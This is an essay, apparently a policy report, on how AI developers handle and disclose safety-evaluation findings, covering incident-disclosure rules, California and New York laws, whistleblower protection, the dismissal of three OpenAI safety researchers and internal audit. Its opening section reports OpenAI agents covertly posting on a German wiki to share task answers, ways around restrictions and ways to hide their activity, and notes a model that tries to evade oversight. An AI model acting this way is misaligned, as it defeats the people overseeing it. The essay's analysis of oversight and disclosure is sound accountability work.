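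Fortune reported in 2024 that Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, had run into problems over research he wanted to publish. Sam Altman had also rebuked Helen Toner, a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. If a board member can be rebuked for a paper, a junior evaluator has good reason to be cautious about publishing.

### The German wiki

The case closest to an evaluator's work began on May 24, 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) started writing on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German website for programmers. They made more than 15,000 edits, sharing answers to the tasks OpenAI had set them, ways around its restrictions and ways to hide what they were doing.

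OpenAI did not disclose any of this before outsiders made it public. The researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found the messages in late August while searching the web for signs of rogue agents. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reported their findings on September 4, and OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day.

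According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), someone on OpenAI's office network was browsing the site by June 21, and the agents' editing stopped the day after. So someone at the company probably noticed 75 days before the public heard, but the records don't identify that person or show what executives knew. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before the report and kept it quiet. Four said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation.

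OpenAI said it had usually treated misalignment as a research question and reported it in documents such as system cards. It said it had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face within a day because that was an ordinary security breach, and that neither it nor the industry had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that OpenAI had signed a European Union code of practice with deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when it arrived, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*.

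Stan (2026) argues in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that OpenAI publishes general categories of risk but withholds specific incidents. That week the company had openly warned that Astra sometimes tries to evade oversight. A general warning is useful, but outsiders can't check it, and it is less damaging to a company than an account that gives a date and names the affected website.

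On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports of six more incidents. Any employee can now flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases that involve third parties generally go on a slower track, for which Fried and Sabin gave no deadline. A repeat of the wiki incident could easily go on that track, because the wiki belonged to a third party. An employee whose colleagues decide against disclosure can appeal to senior leadership, but not to anyone without a stake in the company's reputation.

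The framework is still an improvement, and OpenAI has begun to disclose more. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), an article on the company's dismissal of three researchers, reports that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misbehaviour by its agents. But outsiders found the wiki because the agents had written on a public website, and a worrying score on a biology test leaves no public trace.

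### What drug companies published

Medicine offers better evidence than any of these disputes, because researchers have compared what drug companies published with a nearly complete record of what the companies found. To sell a drug in the United States, a company must give its trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency's reviewers judge each trial by the main outcome the company chose beforehand, but companies and their researchers have much more freedom over what they send to medical journals.

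*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published literature. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published accurately | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

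Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared to show that the drug worked. Of the trials in the FDA's files, 51% did. The drugs' average effect also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. In the full data, the drugs still worked better than a placebo (an inactive pill), but by less than doctors who read the journals had reason to believe.

Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Journals' preference for positive results could help explain the missing trials, but it is a less convincing explanation for the 11 trials whose published versions presented a disappointing result as a success, because somebody had to choose which outcome to emphasise.

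*Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) is a broader review, written for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It combined earlier comparisons between company-funded and other studies of drugs and medical devices. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies had favourable results, for example, about 64% of the company-funded ones would.

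Part of this gap may arise without bias, because companies may choose to test drugs that are likely to work. But Lundh and colleagues also found that the conclusions of company-funded studies matched their own results less often. Poor methods, as measured by standard checks, did not explain the difference, and company-funded trials were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received the drug. A well-run study can still mislead if the sponsor chooses a weak comparison or a generous summary.

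AI developers have at least as much control over evaluators as drug companies have over trials, because they employ the testers, own the model and publish the report. Results about broken safeguards or disobedient agents don't help advertise a model, so developers seem to have much the same incentive to withhold them as drug companies have to withhold failed trials.

### How trial registration works

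Medicine's main remedy was to make researchers register a trial in a public database, such as the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov, before they knew its result. They list the treatment, the planned number of patients and the main outcome they will measure. Outsiders can then see if the trial never appears in a journal or if the published paper emphasises a different outcome.

In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling the first patient. A 2007 US law then required registration of most drug trials beyond the earliest stage. For many of these trials, it also required a public summary of results within a year of completing the main measurements, even if the results were never submitted to a journal. The law allowed fines of $10,000 a day.

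*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart disease trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when registration had become standard for these trials, 2 of 25 did. The fall suggests that researchers had previously been choosing their main outcome after seeing the data, even without a company paying them. Some of the fall may have other causes, such as better ordinary care, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an advantage.

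Registration works less well when nobody enforces it. Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found that researchers had adequately registered fewer than half of 323 published trials, and that 31% of the adequately registered trials had discrepancies between their registered and published main outcomes. The government had not yet fined anyone under the US law when DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under it. They found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all.

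Publication of antidepressant trials did improve. In a 2022 update, Turner and colleagues examined 30 trials of four newer drugs. The FDA had judged half of the trials positive. Researchers had accurately published nearly half of the trials that were not positive, compared with 3 of 36 in the first study. The published results still exaggerated the drugs' effect, but by about half as much as before. Trial registration probably contributed to the improvement, although public criticism, including the first study, may also have changed companies' behaviour.

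### System cards and the new laws

System cards are the closest thing AI has to published trials, but no public register lists the tests a developer planned. Suppose a company runs six independent tests on a dangerous model, and each has a 50% chance of detecting the danger. All six will miss it less than 2% of the time. But if the company can choose which three tests to publish after seeing the results, it can publish a card that shows no sign of danger 66% of the time.

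Until recently the company could also publish the card late or not at all. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing the model's first safety report, explaining that the release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier.

California limited that freedom with SB 53, the same law that makes the largest developers follow their own safety frameworks. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results in the report, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. For models they use only internally, these large developers must send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's emergency office, normally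 every three months, but the public doesn't see these summaries.

Companies still choose the tests and write the summaries. They can redact a report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, as long as they explain why and keep the full version for five years. These exceptions are reasonable, but no official approves a redaction before publication. A developer that ran six tests could describe three in detail and cover the others in a vague sentence, and readers would find it hard to tell that results were missing.

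SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers catastrophic harm, and theft of a model or loss of control over it that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

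The agents on the German wiki injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if it judged that their deception had raised the risk of catastrophe. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover such events. Even when a company reports an incident, California keeps the report confidential and publishes only anonymous annual summaries.

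New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and follows much of California's approach. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, counted from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that spends two months deciding whether its agents' behaviour qualifies could therefore still report on time. OpenAI's voluntary framework covers many more kinds of misbehaviour than either law, but the company can change it at any time.

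Both laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could help evaluators most when they are pressed to soften their wording, because an evaluator whose manager wants to delete a bad result can warn that the remaining text would break the law. California exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The rule should therefore apply to a developer that claims a failed safeguard passed, but it will be much harder to use against an optimistic reading of an ambiguous score. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York.

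A register of safety tests would leave companies less room to choose which results to publish. Before testing a finished model, evaluators could file their planned tests, alarm thresholds and number of attempts with a regulator, confidentially where the details are dangerous. The developer would have to account for every planned test in its system card. Evaluators would still need freedom to run unplanned tests, since some of the most important discoveries are surprises, and they could report those separately. Neither state requires such a register, and the drug trials suggest it would also need someone to check the entries and fine companies that leave results out.

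The false-statement rules depend on enforcement too. A state attorney general who reads only the published card can't know that it differs from an evaluator's draft, so the evaluator may have to tell the state. SB 53 protects some employees who do.

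## Whistleblowing and dismissal

An evaluator who believes a published safety claim is false, or who has lost an argument about a launch, can go to more senior managers, an internal hotline or the board. They can also go outside the company to regulators, independent safety groups or journalists, or they can resign. The law protects some of these choices fairly well but barely protects others, such as talking to outside safety experts, which many evaluators do as part of their ordinary work.

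### What the law protects

Several of the largest AI developers are based in California, so its law matters most. The state has long barred employers from punishing workers who tell a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate about what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. This gave AI evaluators little protection while few laws applied to dangerous models. An evaluator who thought a model could help build a biological weapon, for example, might have had no breach to report.

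SB 53 filled part of the gap in January 2026. It protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most internal safety evaluators. It doesn't cover contractors, or product engineers who come across the same danger. A covered employee can report that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no rule. They can also report a breach of SB 53, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. In either case the employee needs reasonable cause for the belief, but is protected even if it turns out to be wrong.

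The employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report. If a dismissed employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees a great deal, because developers rarely leave written evidence that they meant to retaliate.

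Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give whoever files a report monthly updates and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. But if only four people know the result of a particular biology test, an anonymous report about it may not stay anonymous. Quarterly sharing may also be too slow. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its first public warning about the model, so directors who relied on quarterly reports might not learn of a disputed test until after the launch.

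SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophe limits this protection. An evaluator worried about how a model talks to suicidal teenagers would usually have to find another law the company had broken. New York's general whistleblower law is broader in this respect, since it covers any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The European Union goes further, protecting contractors, trainees and job applicants as well as employees. Its Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An employer who punishes someone after they report a breach has to prove that the report was not the reason. Workers can report internally or go straight to the authorities, who normally have three months to respond. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025.

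The European directive can even protect a worker who goes public, if the authorities received a report and failed to act in time, or if the worker reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. California's SB 53 has no equivalent. But the directive takes effect through each member country's own law, and it is unclear how much it would help an evaluator who works for an American company in San Francisco.

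A bipartisan group of US senators led by Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover contractors and former employees nationwide and let them report serious dangers as well as breaches of the law. Someone who won a case could get their job back with double back pay. The bill has not become law and will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

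| Whom an evaluator in California tells | Legal protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A manager | SB 53 for catastrophic danger or breaches of that law; general law for other breaches | The manager may be the person who overruled them |
| Anonymous internal channel | SB 53 requires one at large developers | Colleagues may guess who wrote the report |
| The board | Probably the same as for other internal reports | Directors may hear too late |
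| Attorney general or a federal agency | SB 53 and general law | Many safety disputes fall outside both |
| An outside safety group | Almost none | Depends on what the company allows |
| The press | Almost none | The company can dismiss or sue |
| Nobody (resignation) | The employee is free to leave | Duties of confidentiality continue, and access ends |

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. The descriptions of their roles here come mostly from *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter the three published a week later. Balesni worked on alignment evaluations, so he was plainly an internal safety evaluator. Korbak studied monitorability, or whether people can follow what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes out, and helped find out why monitorability had fallen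 in Astra. Wang, a programme manager, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

Korbak and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face that summer. Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. An employee in that position has to talk to outsiders about things the company would normally keep secret.

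In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted by Forlini, 2026, in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Nolan noted Bloomberg's report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

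The company later made more accusations but gave little detail. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face case. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said that each of the three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. On October 9 it described a "significant breach of trust". OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

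Each of the three gave a different account of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said that the head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, though he wrote that talking to METR was his job. Nobody told him what he had said wrong or gave him anything in writing.

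Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. At the time, he was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. The letter also says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, that he checked in with his managers throughout, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

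Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but nobody did. She said the executive's messages appeared unlabeled in her own inbox, and when she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

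The three addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. They denied being the source of a September 1 article in The Information about a technique in Astra that might make the model harder to monitor, and said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such techniques. They also mentioned rumours about a "shared board-level memo", which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

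They say in their letter that they acted within "the working norms of the time", that OpenAI was writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and that Korbak "made every effort" to follow them. This is a weaker claim than saying they broke no written rule. OpenAI says the rules were clear but hasn't published them. Both accounts could be true if the company had a strict rule that people routinely ignored, with their managers' knowledge, until it enforced the rule against these three.

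The letter asked OpenAI to preserve monitorability, to set out clearly how staff may work with outside groups, and to keep its September promise to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI agreed, and in an internal memo that the company shared with reporters, a research leader "strongly" endorsed the recommendations and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

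Representative Greg Casar called the dismissals outrageous, said they looked like the firing of whistleblowers, and promised to send OpenAI a demand for transparency. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, reserved judgment on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. He wrote that California law protects people who report internally or to the government, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Nolan quotes him as writing that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to an outside safety organisation, and that the law probably shouldn't protect them.

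Bullock's reading seems correct, but it doesn't settle the whole case. The three had also discussed safety inside the company, and SB 53 protects internal warnings about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. General enthusiasm for monitorability would probably not count as such a warning. If one of the three could show that a protected warning had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

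On October 22, the Journal published a longer account, which the Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). According to the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to exchange self-deleting messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved app but said that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

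A company can reasonably object to disappearing messages about its secrets, since it can't check afterwards what its employees revealed. But security-minded people routinely use disappearing messages, and losing the messages also hurts the researchers, who can no longer show that they didn't reveal the secrets.

### How strong is the case for retaliation?

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes Balesni's belief that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Some evidence supports this. All three had called publicly in September for AI companies to slow down or had drawn attention to safety problems, and all three had pushed for limits that could make OpenAI's models more expensive or slower to build. Korbak had helped outsiders investigate one of the most embarrassing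 incidents in the company's history. Employers with a solid case for dismissal also usually tell the employee what it is.

There is also substantial evidence on the other side. Wang accepts that she opened an executive's email, even if by accident. Some of the three used an unapproved app to talk to an outsider. Signing the petition named after "pacing", Wang's term for slowing development, can hardly explain three dismissals, because 394 OpenAI employees signed it, though a company might single out people it regarded as leaders. OpenAI may also be withholding details because publishing them would reveal the information it was trying to protect, or because its lawyers expect a lawsuit.

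There is too little public evidence to show that OpenAI retaliated. The evidence does show that OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, who say it did not give them an adequate explanation, and that nobody outside the company has reported checking its reasons. The board's Safety and Security Committee could check them without revealing secrets. It could read the policies as they stood in August, ask whether other staff had used Signal without punishment, and compare what Korbak's job required with the information the three shared, before publishing a one-page conclusion.

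In the meantime, three dismissals make punishment look more likely to other evaluators, even if OpenAI was right about all three. Colleagues would know what to avoid if the stated reason were specific, such as sending a design document to a competitor, but a vague reason makes every contact with an outsider look dangerous. According to the letter, former colleagues had become afraid to speak, but nobody has measured how many, and the people who wrote it had an obvious interest in making that claim.

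### Earlier dismissals and warnings

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in April 2024, which The Information reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, was similar in some ways. Aschenbrenner was a researcher on the Superalignment team, not a safety evaluator. According to the account that Mowshowitz relays, he sent some board members a memo after a security incident, arguing that OpenAI was badly protected against foreign spies. The human resources department gave him a warning for going to the board.

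OpenAI later dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking. He says the leak was a document of ideas about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive, and that this was normal practice at the company. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also says the company told him the memo to the board was a major reason it dismissed him instead of giving him another warning. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal.

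In both 2024 and 2026, safety staff lost their jobs after sending material to outside experts. They said that they had removed the secrets and that everyone shared material this way. OpenAI could have prevented some of this confusion after the first case by publishing a rule on how staff may consult outsiders. The three researchers were still asking for such a rule two and a half years after that case.

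In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of AI developers, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to end bans on criticism and to provide an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation. If those routes failed, they wanted companies not to punish people who went public with confidential information about risks. They argued that whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many AI risks came from conduct that was still legal.

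Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the whistleblowers for accusing the company of recklessness while offering few details. The criticism was fair, but the whistleblowers were complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving the details. SB 53 has since met part of their request by requiring an anonymous reporting channel and protecting reports to the state. It does not protect someone who takes the same concern to an independent expert group.

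In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, after she opposed plans to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. Beiermeister was in charge of product policy, not model testing. As in the October cases, the company gave a reason unrelated to safety that outsiders could not check.

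Resignation avoids this kind of dispute, but it often leaves outsiders guessing what went wrong. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic the same month with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". Sharma had led a team that researched safeguards, which is close to an evaluator's work. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he did not accuse Anthropic of hiding a test result or releasing a particular dangerous model, so a regulator had little to investigate.

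Another Anthropic researcher resigned later in the year, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face, and gave dire warnings about where AI was heading. NPR reported that the resignation drew lawmakers' attention. The researcher was protesting against the industry as a whole, largely because of what a rival's models had done. A resignation like this can change the political debate more than an internal report would, but the public learns little from it about whether Anthropic listens to its own evaluators.

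### What the companies promise

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up any rewards for doing so. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and in October it published its policy on raising concerns. The policy offers several ways to report, including an anonymous hotline. It bans retaliation against people who report in good faith and confirms that staff can go to government agencies.

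In the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board when a report concerned the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised that no agreement with staff would stop them from publicly raising safety concerns. This last promise is unusually useful because it protects public statements as well as internal ones. But it limits bans on criticism, not confidentiality agreements, so an evaluator could be free to call a launch reckless in public and still be punished for publishing the test results that proved it.

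Google and Meta rely mainly on their general codes of conduct, which ban retaliation against employees who report possible violations. Staff can use these codes to report anything from bribery to harassment. The investigators behind such a general hotline are experienced, but they may not understand why it matters that a biology test was run with too few attempts. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* included a short passage recognising employees' right to tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

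Like Anthropic's procedure for breaches, the other companies' policies work better for broken rules than for disputed judgments. They also protect whistleblowers mostly through promises that the company interprets. In October, OpenAI itself investigated the alleged leak, judged the three researchers and announced the result.

A developer could make its promises more believable by letting someone outside management review the dismissal of any safety evaluator. It could also publish how many reports its hotline received each year, how many it upheld, and how many of the people who made reports had left within a year.

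### What happens to people who expose misconduct

There are too few known cases from AI developers to calculate how often whistleblowers suffer for speaking out. Corporate fraud is better documented. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who first exposed each one.

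Excluding the cases that companies revealed themselves, employees exposed 17% of the frauds, outside auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%. Employees had found out things that auditors and the SEC missed or failed to report. The same may be true at AI developers, where outsiders can check only a small part of the work.

In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person said that the company had dismissed them, forced them to quit or significantly changed their responsibilities, even though the whistleblowers in these large cases usually turned out to be right. The figure is probably too high for whistleblowers in general, because it leaves out people who stayed anonymous and those who got the problem fixed by telling a manager before it became a scandal. It also relies on the employees' own allegations.

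An evaluator who believed the 82% figure would need a very good reason to speak up. For the hypothetical evaluator with $3 million to lose, that figure would raise the expected cost of objecting from $600,000 to $2.46 million. The comparison is rough, because some people in the study only got a worse job, but it helps explain why so few employees come forward.

Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep a share of the money it recovers, which is especially relevant in healthcare because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The reward may not explain the whole gap, since healthcare may differ in other ways, such as having more professionals with duties to patients. No similar reward exists for reporting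 a dangerous AI model.

Companies whose staff made more reports through internal hotlines, however, later had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found this in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), which examined more than a million reports by employees of American public companies. According to a 2018 summary of the work in Harvard Business Review, a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

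Lawsuits fell as reports rose, which suggests that many reports reached managers early enough for them to fix something. If more reports had meant more wrongdoing, lawsuits should have risen too. The study can't establish that the hotline caused the improvement, because a well-run company may both encourage reports and avoid trouble for other reasons. Still, it gives a board good reason to worry when a safety hotline receives no reports. If evaluators at an AI developer report nothing, they are more likely to be unaware of the channel or to distrust it than to agree with every launch.

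The two studies conflict less than they first seem to, because they cover different kinds of report. The people in the fraud study had mostly exposed problems that their companies had not fixed, while most hotline reports are about smaller matters that a manager can correct without admitting to a scandal. An evaluator's report that a test ran with the wrong settings is like the hotline reports, but a report that the chief executive misled the public about a model is much more like the frauds.

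### Should evaluators get rewards?

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. It restricts rewards for people whose main duties are compliance or internal audit, because it already expects them to find misconduct and report it internally, and it doesn't want them to withhold their findings to get a reward.

Compliance staff can still qualify for an award if they have reason to believe that a report is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. Otherwise they must normally wait 120 days after telling the responsible people inside the company. In 2014 the SEC paid more than $300,000 to an audit and compliance employee whose company had failed to act within that time. In 2015 it paid a compliance officer between $1.4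 million and $1.6 million under the exception for substantial injury.

It is unclear whether the SEC would count an AI evaluator as compliance staff. Testing a model resembles quality control as much as legal compliance, but evaluators who check whether the company has followed its own safety framework are closer to auditors. The question has had practical importance since Anthropic listed its shares in November. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders, even if only to their managers. An Anthropic evaluator who thinks the company has misled investors about a model's safety may now be able to rely on two laws. They would have to present a concern about public safety as one about shareholders' money, which is awkward but may sometimes work.

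A reward for AI evaluators could follow the same pattern, with payment only after they had told the company and given it time to act. The waiting period would have to be much shorter than 120 days, because a company can test, finish and release a model several times in that period. Rewards also tempt people to exaggerate, and to stay silent until a small problem grows large enough to earn a reward. Protecting evaluators' jobs and incomes seems a better place to start, because they already have a duty to report what they find.

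### The developers' case for secrecy

AI developers have strong reasons to control what leaves the company. Criminals could remove the safeguards from a stolen model, and a less careful company could use details of a training method to catch up. Some of the evaluators' own results, such as the browser attacks, are also dangerous to release. Aschenbrenner himself had complained that OpenAI's secrets were too easy to steal. A company could not reliably protect its secrets if every employee decided which ones were safe to share.

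OpenAI's statement that it cannot do its work "without a high degree of trust" is partly self-serving, but it has some merit. If researchers come to suspect that safety evaluators will pass on what they hear, the evaluators will lose the early warnings they get from working beside developers.

Secrecy is a much weaker reason for keeping safety concerns from the government. Federal trade secret law protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. The European directive also protects people who reveal a trade secret if they reasonably believed it was necessary to expose a breach. Many safety complaints don't require revealing technical secrets. An evaluator doesn't have to explain how the model works to tell the attorney general that a manager shortened a test from four weeks to one.

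Monitorability is a harder case because the same fact can be both a trade secret and a sign of danger. If a new architecture lets a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read, outside experts need to know something about the architecture to judge the risk, but competitors would want that information too. Balesni and Korbak worked on this problem. Banning all discussion of the architecture would leave the company alone to judge a risk that could affect everyone, while allowing unrestricted discussion would reveal some of its most valuable research.

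Companies already let lawyers and accountants see confidential information under strict duties. An AI developer could similarly name outside experts whom evaluators may consult, have them sign confidentiality agreements, and provide a messaging system that keeps a record both sides can check. It could list the few subjects that always need permission and answer requests within a day or two. An evaluator who used the system honestly would have proof of what they had shared, which would make it much harder for the company to cite a breach of trust as the reason for dismissing them.

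## Protected roles inside a company: internal audit and aviation certification

Internal auditors and aircraft certifiers also work for the companies they check, but rules protect them more firmly than AI developers' promises protect safety evaluators. Internal auditors answer to the board of directors as well as to managers. At Boeing, about 1,000 employees certify the company's aircraft on behalf of the US government, and federal law forbids their managers to interfere.

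### How internal audit works

Internal auditors, the third line in the three lines model, check a company's controls on everything from expense claims to computer security. The Institute of Internal Auditors' standards require the board to authorise the head of audit's appointment and removal. The head of audit must also have opportunities to speak to directors without executives in the room.

The institute's rule on pay is weaker. In its 2024 standards, the institute asks the board only to give senior managers its views on the head of audit's performance and pay. The previous version listed approving that pay among a board's usual tasks. A finance director can therefore still strongly influence the bonus of the person who audits the finance department.

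*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual yearly cycle of internal audit. The head of audit assesses the company's risks and proposes an audit plan for the next 12 months, which the board approves. Auditors typically examine high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two or three years. For each audit, they interview staff, collect documents, test whether the controls work in practice and write a report. They then track whether managers fix the problems.

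An internal auditor at an AI developer might report that evaluators had less time than the company's rules required for three of the last five models, that the same executive had approved every exception, and that nobody had told the board. The auditor would not usually decide whether a model was dangerous.

Direct access to the board can help internal auditors get around an executive who obstructs them. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit at the telecommunications company WorldCom, was looking into suspicious entries in its accounts. Her boss, the chief financial officer Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the audit. Cooper went to the chair of the board's audit committee instead. Within weeks the board had dismissed Sullivan, and WorldCom had disclosed $3.8 billion in false accounting. But the scheme had been running for more than a year by then. Despite its access to the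 board, Cooper's department had not found it sooner because it had mostly looked for ways to save money and left the accounts to an outside firm.

Managers can also influence auditors without removing them. For *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed several hundred heads of internal audit in North America. Of these, 55% said they had been told at least once to leave out or change an important finding, and 49% said they had been told not to audit a high-risk area. The figures don't show how many obeyed. In *Internal Auditors' Roles* (2013), Mélanie Roussy interviewed internal auditors in Quebec's public sector and found that they tended to see themselves as the top manager's helpers and protectors. This is understandable, since auditors see managers every day and directors a few times a year.

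### Schuett's case for AI developers

Schuett thinks AI developers should set up internal audit despite these weaknesses. Auditors could examine how a company chooses its safety tests and find out what tests other developers run, which might reveal a danger nobody had thought to test for. They could sit in on discussions of test results and challenge optimistic readings. They could also hire outsiders to attack the company's security and check whether staff were following the safety framework or only ticking boxes.

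The board would also benefit from internal audit, because directors who can block a model need a source of information that the chief executive doesn't control. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors reportedly dismissed Sam Altman partly because they felt he had withheld information from them. Schuett does not claim that auditors would have changed the outcome.
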